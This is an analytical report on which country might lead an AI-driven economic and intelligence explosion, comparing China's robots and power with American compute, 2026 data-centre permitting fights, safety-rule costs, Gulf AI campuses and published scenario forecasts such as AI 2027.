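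Foreign brands still supplied 45% of the robots installed in China, and their sales grew faster than those of Chinese brands. Japan and Germany remain important suppliers of precision machine tools and robot parts. China could probably manage without some of these imports, but losing them would first hurt the factories with the most demanding requirements.

Humanoid robots are still too rare to change the comparison. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that companies had made fewer than 100,000 by 2025, compared with 5 million industrial robots in use. China's Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* cites an Epoch AI estimate that output could reach 5–15 million a year by 2030 if demand surged. Carmakers and electronics firms have much of the equipment and many of the suppliers needed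 for this, which should help all five countries, especially China.

### Would China's base be enough?

China would have a big advantage while AI was still directing human workers. It has roughly 120 million manufacturing workers, compared with about 10 million in Japan. The Chinese figure is inferred from a density of 166 robots per 10,000 workers and the total of about 2 million industrial robots reported in IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Each Chinese worker produces roughly $39,000 of value a year, and each Japanese worker $87,000. Part of that difference reflects prices and types of product, but it suggests that Chinese factories have more to gain from better management.

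Supplier networks would also help. A robot maker needs motors, gears, sensors, batteries and metal parts, and engineers who can fix the production line when a part doesn't fit. A company whose suppliers are an hour away can change a design within days. Binder's example of very fast construction is a Tesla factory in Shanghai that was built in 168 days.

Binder's model of the US economy shows that an existing industrial base would save the most time early on. The US makes many consumer goods and services but relatively little machinery and metal, so its output could not start doubling every year straight away. Energy output, which Binder uses as a rough measure of the whole economy, would take about four to five years to double after full automation, while the next doubling would take only 2.3 years in a typical case. China already uses about twice as much electricity as the US and makes far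 more steel, so it could probably get through this early phase sooner. If output then doubled annually, each year saved would leave China with twice as much industry later on as it would otherwise have had.

In the same model, US output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the US makes so little now compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity would be the slowest of the important sectors to expand. An American lead in AI might therefore make up for a shortage of machine builders more easily than for a shortage of power stations. But the model has a single planner who puts every investment where it helps growth most, and real companies would take longer. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but expects China to grow somewhat faster than the US because its economy relies more on labour.

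A shortage of chips could stop China from making full use of its industrial base. Every automated worker needs computing power, whether or not it has a robot body. Binder's middle estimate is that a server with eight H100s could do the work of about 130 people, or 16 per chip. The top five Chinese developers have the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s. If they used none for research, that would be enough to do the work of 26 million people, about a fifth of China's manufacturing workforce. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would add enough for another 2.5 to 6.5 million. The top five American developers have enough for about 280 million.

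These numbers depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If a robot needed ten times as much compute, China's leading developers could run fewer than 3 million automated workers. If it needed a tenth as much, they could run more than two automated workers for every person China's factories now employ, and chips would hardly limit the first wave of automation.

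Readers of Binder's series disagreed about whether chips would hold back growth more generally. One thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that companies could make up for long delays by building more capacity, but acknowledged that grouping chips with other products might hide a bottleneck. The problem is more immediate for China, since it can't buy the EUV machines that its competitors use.

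An AI leader without enough factories could try to buy access to them, copy them or build its own. With Japan, Germany and South Korea as partners, the US would start with a combined 30% of world manufacturing by value, slightly more than China. Together the four countries install about 130,000 robots a year, a little over a third as many as China. Good AI might also make it quick to copy Chinese machines, but the US would still need suppliers and trained workers to build them. China could also refuse to sell machines to the US, as it has with some raw materials.

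Building new capacity would be slow if AI ran into the usual physical delays. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops beyond better algorithms may take five to 20 years rather than a few months. On that timescale, a Chinese lead in factories could last many times longer than an American lead in AI models, unless the US kept its best AI out of China's reach.

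### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the AI leader could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative sizes. But if AI lets a country turn output into more workers and better technology, its growth rate may rise with its size. In Davidson's simple model, output follows

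Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the speed. Take two countries that start at 3 and 1. By the time the larger one has doubled to 6, the smaller one has reached only 1.2, so a threefold lead has become fivefold. The gap keeps widening without any further advantage in AI.

Because other countries can trade with each other, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The US produces about 25%, so the countries producing the other 75% could outgrow it together. Davidson thinks the US might pass half through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would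 bring the share to 73%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if the most advanced AI required a huge industrial build-up.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be costly. Davidson imagines that it might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have that share afterwards, and if its economy later doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms, or cut its trade ties gradually.

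Davidson gives more weight to the objection that technology spreads. An American AI company would have plenty of cognitive labour to sell, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are abroad. Its AI might, for example, show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. Competing American companies would all want such deals, and if the US government banned the deals, the companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after human-level AI to take place outside the US, even if the US has a big lead in AI. The leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Davidson thinks a US-led bloc that extended today's chip controls would be most likely to try this.

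A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought a head start would matter much more. The commenter argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it was years, or perhaps only months, ahead in the intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. The commenter's reason was that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If the leader's technology improved at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still take months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete.

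Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying a product should be easier than inventing it. The commenter answered that AI six months behind the leader's might be far too slow. Davidson agreed this was plausible in a very fast software explosion, where six months could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute. But German companies might be able to rent the leader's own AI if several American developers were competing for customers. Once software progress slowed, everyone would get roughly equally good AI, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come.

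They also disagreed about bargaining power. Davidson argued that a company such as ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. The commenter thought a leader with far superior AI could buy the company, hire away its staff or go to its suppliers. Davidson expected going around ASML to still take many months.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the think tank RAND, modelled when a lead grows by itself. Using AI generates data that improves it, better AI gets used more, and the income pays for more hardware. When hardware is plentiful, a lead grows if

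β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

where β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and the two λs are the rates at which a follower closes the gaps in technology and use. So a leader can pull away even if its technology steadily spreads to others, as long as it gains more from using AI than it loses to copying.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. In 39–62% of them, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96% of those cases, a lead in AI technology directly helped that lead grow. But Sytsma sampled the strength of this effect uniformly from a range that was five-eighths positive, so the high share of runaway leads partly reflects the choice of range. In about 4% of the extreme cases, the leader pulled away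 mainly by reinvesting its income in hardware. This route most resembles winning through industry, and it was slower and easier for the follower to interrupt.

Much therefore depends on how many times physical capital can double before the follower gets comparable AI. With a seven-month lead and a one-year doubling time, the leader's industry would grow about 1.5-fold before the follower could start. With a three-month doubling time, it would grow fivefold, which would be enough to overcome the threefold disadvantage in the earlier example but not China's ninefold lead in new robots.

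## Regulation, political systems and the Gulf states

How fast a country can double its industry depends partly on what its government and citizens will allow. This is one reason Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian states might have an edge in a full-stack explosion.

In a footnote, they add that authoritarian states might also keep savings rates higher. Higher savings would speed growth, because output that people consume can't be used to build new factories. Suppose an automated economy would double every year if it reinvested all its output. It would take about two years to double if it reinvested half, and about four if it reinvested a quarter. After eight years, a country that reinvested half would have grown 16-fold, and one that reinvested a quarter only fourfold.

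This example assumes that countries invest only their own savings, but they can also draw on foreign investment. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to help pay for data centres in the US in return for American chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Democracies can also cut consumption in an emergency. At the height of the Second World War, the US government spent around 40% of national output on the war.

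Regulatory permissiveness has at least four parts: permits for land and power, the consent of people who live nearby, rules on AI itself, and the state's ability to direct capital. A government can be permissive about some and strict about others. China, for example, approves power stations quickly but censors chatbots.

### Permits for land and power

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reports that it changes how agencies review projects under three major environmental laws, limits who can sue, and makes it harder for courts to block construction. Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue instead of five years, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Administration officials say the law could enable $1.5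 trillion of energy investment.

The law will help data centres mostly by speeding up permits for the power plants and transmission lines that supply them. Data centres themselves usually don't need federal permits, as Hunter (2026) points out in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*. Faster permits won't shorten the wait for transformers and gas turbines.

BAAJA also makes data centres pay for their own grid connections (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026). Developers would probably accept that cost if they got power sooner, since a year's delay costs them more than paying double for electricity would.

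The US can change its permitting rules, but not quickly. Some version of this reform had been stuck in Congress for decades, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026). The House passed it by 249 votes to 176, after midterm elections held amid growing public anger at data centres.

In the Freedom Frequency essay, Dan Wang writes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity since 2020, while the US has added roughly 200. Permits explain only part of the difference. American electricity demand had barely grown for more than a decade before the AI boom, so utilities had little reason to build.

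### Local consent

Local opposition to data centres grew rapidly in 2026. By early November, a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia had found more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states, according to Hunter. Of the moratoriums the group reviewed, local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. The number fell to 28 in September.

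Voters were even more hostile. On November 3, they approved 33 of 34 ballot measures that restricted data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them. The measures in favour won an average of 20% of the vote. Communities that put data centres on the ballot may not represent the whole country, but a Gallup survey in March also found that 71% of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area.

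The number of moratoriums exaggerates their effect on AI companies. Many places that passed one had no project to stop, most pauses last about a year, and the US has more than 20,000 city and county governments where developers could try instead. Some voters wanted better terms rather than a ban. In Perry, Ohio, voters demanded financial guarantees from data centre companies that receive tax breaks.

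State governments can do more damage to a developer's plans. In July, New York's governor stopped construction of large data centres for up to a year, the first statewide moratorium, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). A few weeks later, Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that other governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow.

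Texas matters much more, because it is due to get a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure, according to a CNN estimate cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals to power up large new data centres in August and stopped environmental permits for them in September. The state resumed the environmental permits by November 16, less than two weeks after Abbott lost the election, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. The legislature meets in January, according to *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026).

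By a rough calculation, a one-year halt in Texas could at most reduce a tenfold American compute lead, counted by location, to about 8.5-fold. American compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so each existing unit would normally gain another 1.5 units. If the halt removed a quarter of those additions, the total would reach 2.1 units instead of 2.5. The real loss would be smaller, because most sites due to open within a year already have their permits and companies could install some of the chips in other states.

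Opposition could have a much bigger effect on a full-stack explosion, which would require years of building mines, fabs, power lines and robot factories. China's government can override local objections more easily, and it may face fewer of them. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. But people who are optimistic about AI can still object to a nearby data centre.

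### What safety rules would cost

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that AI safety rules would weaken the US's position against China too little to matter. Critics often warn that such rules would make the US lose the race.

Alexander starts with laws that require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, do similar testing on budgets that Alexander puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company would pay more, perhaps $25 million. If training GPT-6 cost $25–75 billion, testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1%. Outside audits and checks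 on the location of chips, which safety advocates are likely to ask for next, might add another 1%. With a tenfold advantage in total compute, the US could then train a model

10 / 1.02 ≈ 9.8

times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

The assumed training cost was far too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which took fewer than 10^26 operations each. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 66 million H100-hours, which would cost about $130 million at $2 an hour. Testing at $25 million would add 19% to that.

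But a company's testing programme covers all its models, so its total spending is a better basis for comparison. At Epoch AI's construction costs, building the compute of an average top-five American developer would cost about $119 billion, or $30 billion a year over four years. One per cent of that annual cost is $300 million, twelve times Alexander's figure for testing. The estimate therefore looks reasonable for the largest companies, though a smaller developer could find the same rules expensive.

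The state laws of 2026 fit the estimate fairly well. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has already taken the next step Alexander expected. According to Morrison Foerster, its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of these requirements makes a company get permission before training a model.

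A rule that did so could cause a much larger loss. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 2% loss sets a company back about three days. Halting all its AI development for a month would leave it with 17% less effective compute than it would otherwise have had. The table compares these losses with others. Alexander gives the first and last figures, and the rest are rough calculations.

| Change | What remains of a tenfold US lead |
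|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 |
| Texas adds no compute for a year and no other state replaces it | 8.5 |
| A rule halts American AI development for a month | 8.3 |
| Ten separate rules each add 10% to costs | 3.9 |
| The US sells advanced chips to China | about 2 |

Alexander considers the objection that there could be ten more expensive rules, but even those would cost the US less than the chip sales that some opponents of safety rules support. Alexander advocates for AI safety and has an interest in making its costs look small, but the comparison would still hold if the estimate were several times too low.

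Safety rules might even increase the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights, and preventing a single theft could save months of progress. Location checks on chips would make smuggling harder.

The cost of rules for businesses that use AI is harder to estimate. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, which would require schools, hospitals and employers that use AI to make decisions to assess it for discrimination every year and let people appeal those decisions. Such rules would barely affect a software explosion inside a few companies, but in a full-stack explosion, similar rules for factories and building sites could delay millions of robots.

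China has strict AI rules too. Its 2023 measures require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment before launch. The measures exempt systems that companies don't offer to the public, so the rules would do little to slow an intelligence explosion inside a Chinese lab. But complying with them takes up engineers' time and could delay products that bring in revenue.

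### Lawyers, engineers and the power to direct capital

Wang calls the US a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state". American law protects inventions and fortunes, which encourages people to start companies. China's government can concentrate resources on enormous projects, such as generating enough electricity for every data centre. Wang used to think this would give China the better chance of winning in the long run, because it would have almost every other advantage once it solved its shortage of chips.

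Over the past year, Wang has become more doubtful. The compute gap keeps widening, and Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Beijing also wants its AI companies to buy domestic chips, which helps Huawei but leaves AI developers with worse hardware now. A stronger chip industry might more than make up for this if the intelligence explosion is slow, but if it is fast, China would have held back its own AI companies without benefiting from it.

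State-directed investment can also waste a lot of money. Hongxin Semiconductor, a company in Wuhan with local government backing, planned to invest 128 billion yuan in advanced chipmaking. The project collapsed without producing a chip, and the company told its remaining staff to leave in 2021. A government that funds many projects can afford some failures, but local officials competing to attract prestigious industries may fund companies with no realistic way to succeed.

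The Chinese government's power to push projects through also lets it stop them. Wang notes that Chinese technology entrepreneurs have been cautious since Beijing's 2020 crackdown on Alibaba founder Jack Ma and others. A founder who expects the state to take control of a successful company has less reason to build one. This fear could matter most during a software explosion, when an AI company might suddenly become powerful enough to worry the Communist Party.

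The contrast between lawyers and engineers also fits electricity better than AI data centres, which China has shown no sign of building faster than the US. In 2026, voters, local councils and governors imposed most of the new limits on American data centres, while Congress was making it harder to sue, so lawyers weren't the main obstacle.

The case for an authoritarian advantage is strongest where a government already knows what to build, such as power stations, railways or more copies of a working factory, and weaker where progress depends on trying many ideas and dropping the bad ones. A full-stack explosion would need both kinds of work, although by then capable AI might do more of the experimenting, leaving construction as the slower part.

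### The Gulf campuses so far

The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy, plenty of capital and governments that can approve projects quickly, but far less industry than China. This makes them a good test of how far permissive regulation can take a country without a large industrial base. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) warns that non-democratic states with these advantages could build more AI compute than the US unless Washington adds safeguards.

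The most advanced project is in Abu Dhabi, where the US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW AI campus in May 2025. It is the largest such project outside the US, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The campus's first part, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle and other companies.

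*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj 2026) reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts (MW) were complete by December 8, 2026. That was about 19 months after the campus was unveiled, close to the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a large UAE project needs to go from approval to running its first chips. If the computing equipment could use all 200 MW, the buildings could run about 87,000 B300 chips, or about 6% of the compute of an average top-five American developer.

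Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its state-backed company Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September, Humain had just chosen an infrastructure contractor for a separate 6 GW campus. A month later, Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100 MW site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

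Humain's financing shows a similar gap between plans and chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a Saudi state fund agreed in November to lend Humain up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 GW. It agreed to lend only $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 MW. Preparing power early makes sense, but grid connections add no compute until the chips arrive.

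The UAE and Saudi Arabia would not come close to overtaking the US even if they finished all three planned campuses, which total 12.5 GW. American AI chips probably use about 40 GW at the end of 2026, and on current trends the US would add another 12.5 GW in under six months.

The UAE might also struggle to power its full campus. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The Gulf has plenty of gas and sunshine, but it would still have to build the power plants.

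### Imported chips and a regional war

The Gulf states depend on the US for chips. Egan reports that a deal with the US would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If all of them were B300s, each year's imports would equal over a third of what an average top-five American developer has now. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, The Straits Times reports. If the UAE broke these terms, Washington could refuse future export licences, and quick approvals at home wouldn't make up for the missing chips.

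Neither country has a frontier developer, so both would need someone else's models to make the best use of their chips. They could recruit foreign researchers with high salaries, but a few good hires would not match the accumulated methods of a leading lab.

The war between Iran and the US and Israel, which began in February 2026, showed that data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to military attack. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In an April video that included a map, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

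Officials now plan to spread the rest of the 5 GW project across the UAE and are considering underground buildings and air defences, according to Reuters' sources in the Straits Times report. G42 says the work is going as planned. Protecting data centres from missiles is much harder for a government than waiving planning rules. Smaller, protected sites would be harder to destroy, but they would probably cost more and take longer to build.

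### What a host can control

A state that hosts chips can cut off their power, seize them or demand payment for leaving them alone. This matters more the more chips it hosts. The Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 MW would be about 0.5% of the power that American AI chips use in the United States. If American companies used all 12.5 GW of the planned Gulf capacity on top of 40 GW at home, the hosts could switch off nearly a quarter of the total, a threat that an AI company in a close race would take seriously.

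Seizing the chips would have limited value. The first Abu Dhabi buildings could hold 87,000 B300s, about two-thirds of what an average top-five Chinese developer has. That would be enough to run a strong model, but the US could stop sending new chips and spare parts. If American compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the seized compute would shrink by 60% relative to it in a year.

A host state could gain far more from copying a frontier model than from keeping the hardware. Companies have to load a model's weights onto the chips to run it, so a host with access to the building might try to steal the weights. Hardware encryption and strict limits on building access would make theft harder. American companies could also keep their best internal models in the United States and use Gulf sites to serve customers, which would leave hosts with little influence over a software explosion.

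Some of the Saudi capacity is already for foreign companies. In a new Humain plan, 50 of the 84 MW are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first customer at Humain's Red Sea campus is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). These customers, rather than Humain, would normally decide how the chips are used.

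The Gulf states can also buy stakes in the leading AI companies. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round worth $20–30 billion. Shareholders would benefit if OpenAI led an intelligence explosion, and a large investor might get early access to its models. But a minority stake would not let a Gulf government decide how OpenAI used those models.

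A slower explosion would give the hosts more bargaining power. In Binder's model, electricity expands more slowly than any other important sector, so sunny land with quick approvals could become very valuable once robots were building most of the machines. Gulf governments could demand chips, robots and access to the best models in exchange for energy. They would still depend on other countries for most of the factories, unless they used those robots to build their own.

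## What the scenario analyses predict

Several writers have tried to combine chips, power, factories and politics in one account of who would lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. *Why America Wins*, published by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, explains why the American company stays ahead.

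Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes one future in which the US tightens its chip controls and one in which it doesn't. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which its author wrote over three Sundays and posted on the forum LessWrong, an American company wins in one branch and China wins in the other. Davidson and colleagues give no dates but sketch three paths an intelligence explosion might take, which they call gradual, bumpy and rapid.

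| Scenario | AI takes over AI research | US-to-China compute gap | Main limit on progress | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | About 2027 | Not given | Power for the largest clusters | US, if it protects its secrets |
| *AI 2027* | September 2027 | 7 | Compute for experiments | An American company, by months |
| *Why America Wins* | 2027–2028 | 5 | Compute for experiments | US, by 3–6 months |
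| *2028*, tighter controls | By 2028 | About 11 | Compute | US, by 12–24 months |
| *2028*, no new controls | By 2028 | Smaller | Compute | US by a few months in models, but China adopts AI faster |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast branch | Early 2033 | Not given | Finding a better algorithm | An American company |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow branch | Mid-2030s | China makes more chips | Chips and robots | China |

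### Forecasts that moved back and forth

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027, and by September it has an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were later. By January 2026, they had moved their estimates back further, to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

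A month later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion beat the forecast of $18 billion, but AI was speeding up research less than the story assumed, mainly because its authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

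Forecast timelines then shortened again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their views much more. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

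All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

This forecast relies heavily on METR's report, which gave a wide range for Anthropic's speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right to credit reinforcement learning, automation has contributed much less. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%, so the group may need to change its model as well as the inputs. However, Lifland and colleagues get dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 from several simple trend lines, most of which assume no further acceleration from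 automation.

Forecasters outside the group expected slower progress. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a February 2026 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave artificial general intelligence a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that reviewed the *AI 2027* models before publication, predicted delays from research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters called many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

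A difference of a few years in when the intelligence explosion happens could change who leads it. AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in a strong position if it didn't happen until the 2030s. At the start of 2026, the group expected superintelligence to arrive in that decade.

### China's share of compute

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and 10% in August 2027, when American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. Beijing responds to the shortage by pooling research. Chinese AI companies first share ideas, then models and data centres, until the best researchers work in one project led by DeepCent. The government sends most new chips to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027, the site has the equivalent of five million H100s.

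The predicted national shares are close to Epoch AI's count of 72% and 10%. The predicted pooling has not happened so far. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called the passage about China's national AI push more of a miss, because news would probably have got out if Beijing had merged its AI projects.

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain. The top five Chinese developers together have almost half as much as an average top-five American developer, so the scenario's numbers would fit surprisingly well if China merged them.

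The story was less accurate about where China's chips would come from. In it, smugglers bring in about 450,000 H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 for 2025. But Huawei makes 800,000, while IFP's estimate for 2026 is 155,000–400,000. The story also leaves out chips rented abroad, which probably provide China with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. China's total may therefore be close to the total in the story, but Washington can cut off much more of it than the story implies.

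*Why America Wins* starts from slightly different compute shares for 2024, with 75% for the US and 15% for China. AI Futures Project expected China to put two-thirds of its compute into one national project, which would leave the top American company with 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as that project. This assumption was meant to be cautious, since it means China pools almost all of its compute and the US almost none.

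The same essay dismisses the idea that China could make up for this with more researchers. It estimates that AI could multiply the research workforce a thousandfold, with every AI as good as the best humans, and still make progress only 25 times as fast because experiments need compute. On that scale, it argues, having two to four times as much talent would hardly register. The numbers don't quite support this. If speed followed a power law, a thousandfold increase that gives a 25-fold speed-up would imply an exponent of

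ln 25 / ln 1,000 ≈ 0.47

and four times the talent would make research up to 1.9 times as fast. That is as much as Parrack expects from 3.5 times the compute. The essay's better argument is that the US also recruits researchers from all over the world, so China may not have a talent advantage at all. Once AI does the research, human talent would matter much less in either country.

### Theft and the length of the lead

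In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected American companies to develop an algorithmic lead equivalent to having 10 or even 100 times as much compute, then lose it because of poor security. He wrote that someone could explain the key ideas behind a frontier model in an hour-long call, and Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that lead amounts to one to two years. The actual lag is shorter, at about seven months, but distillation and published research could explain that without theft.

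In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. They expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the transfer and improve its security. Beijing therefore has to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. DeepCent gets the stolen model running within weeks, but in August it still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the compute. This estimate assumes that research speed is proportional to compute. With Parrack's exponent, DeepCent would progress at about 70% of OpenBrain's pace, and the theft would help it considerably more.

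It is too early to check the prediction about February 2027, but the authors have become no more confident in American security. In August, they judged OpenAI and Anthropic less secure than the scenario assumes for mid-2026, because the companies were not yet secure against AI agents, though their model weights might be safer. In November, Lifland and colleagues thought China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights too.

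In Anthropic's *2028*, the lead depends mainly on US policy. Anthropic thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stops chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and large-scale distillation. In the scenario where the US does nothing or loosens its controls, Chinese models stay a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces and sells cheap AI services around the world.

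An American lead of 24 months by the end of 2028 would require an abrupt change. If China is seven months behind at the end of 2026, its developers would have to take the next two years to cover the ground that American developers covered in the last seven months of 2026. A 12-month lead is easier to imagine, since Chinese developers would need two years to cover what Americans covered in 19 months.

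Events since May fit parts of both futures. The US has restricted remote access, as Anthropic wanted, but Moonshot's October model was only about four months behind in UK AISI's cyber tests. Moonshot had trained that model before the restriction took effect.

Anthropic's argument also rests on the May paper's claim that most gains in AI capabilities have historically come from using more compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has since credited algorithms for most of the recent growth. Both could be true of different periods. But the larger the share of recent progress that came from algorithms, the more Anthropic's 12 to 24 months depend on keeping secrets as well as controlling chips.

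### What holds progress back

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expected power to be the main limit. The largest future cluster might need 100 gigawatts, and China had built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the US had in total. He argued that China's 7-nanometre chips were good enough, even at two or three times the cost, because making the processor accounts for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia chip.

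The point about cost still looks right, but the number of chips turned out to matter more. Aschenbrenner called China's production volume a critical open question, and wondered in a footnote why the US had not restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. The US did so later that year. China has had too few chips to gain the advantage from its electricity that Aschenbrenner feared.

*AI 2027* places the main limit on AI progress inside the AI company. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its best model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. That is equivalent to 15 million researchers working at human speed, but algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because the copies have to wait for experiments.

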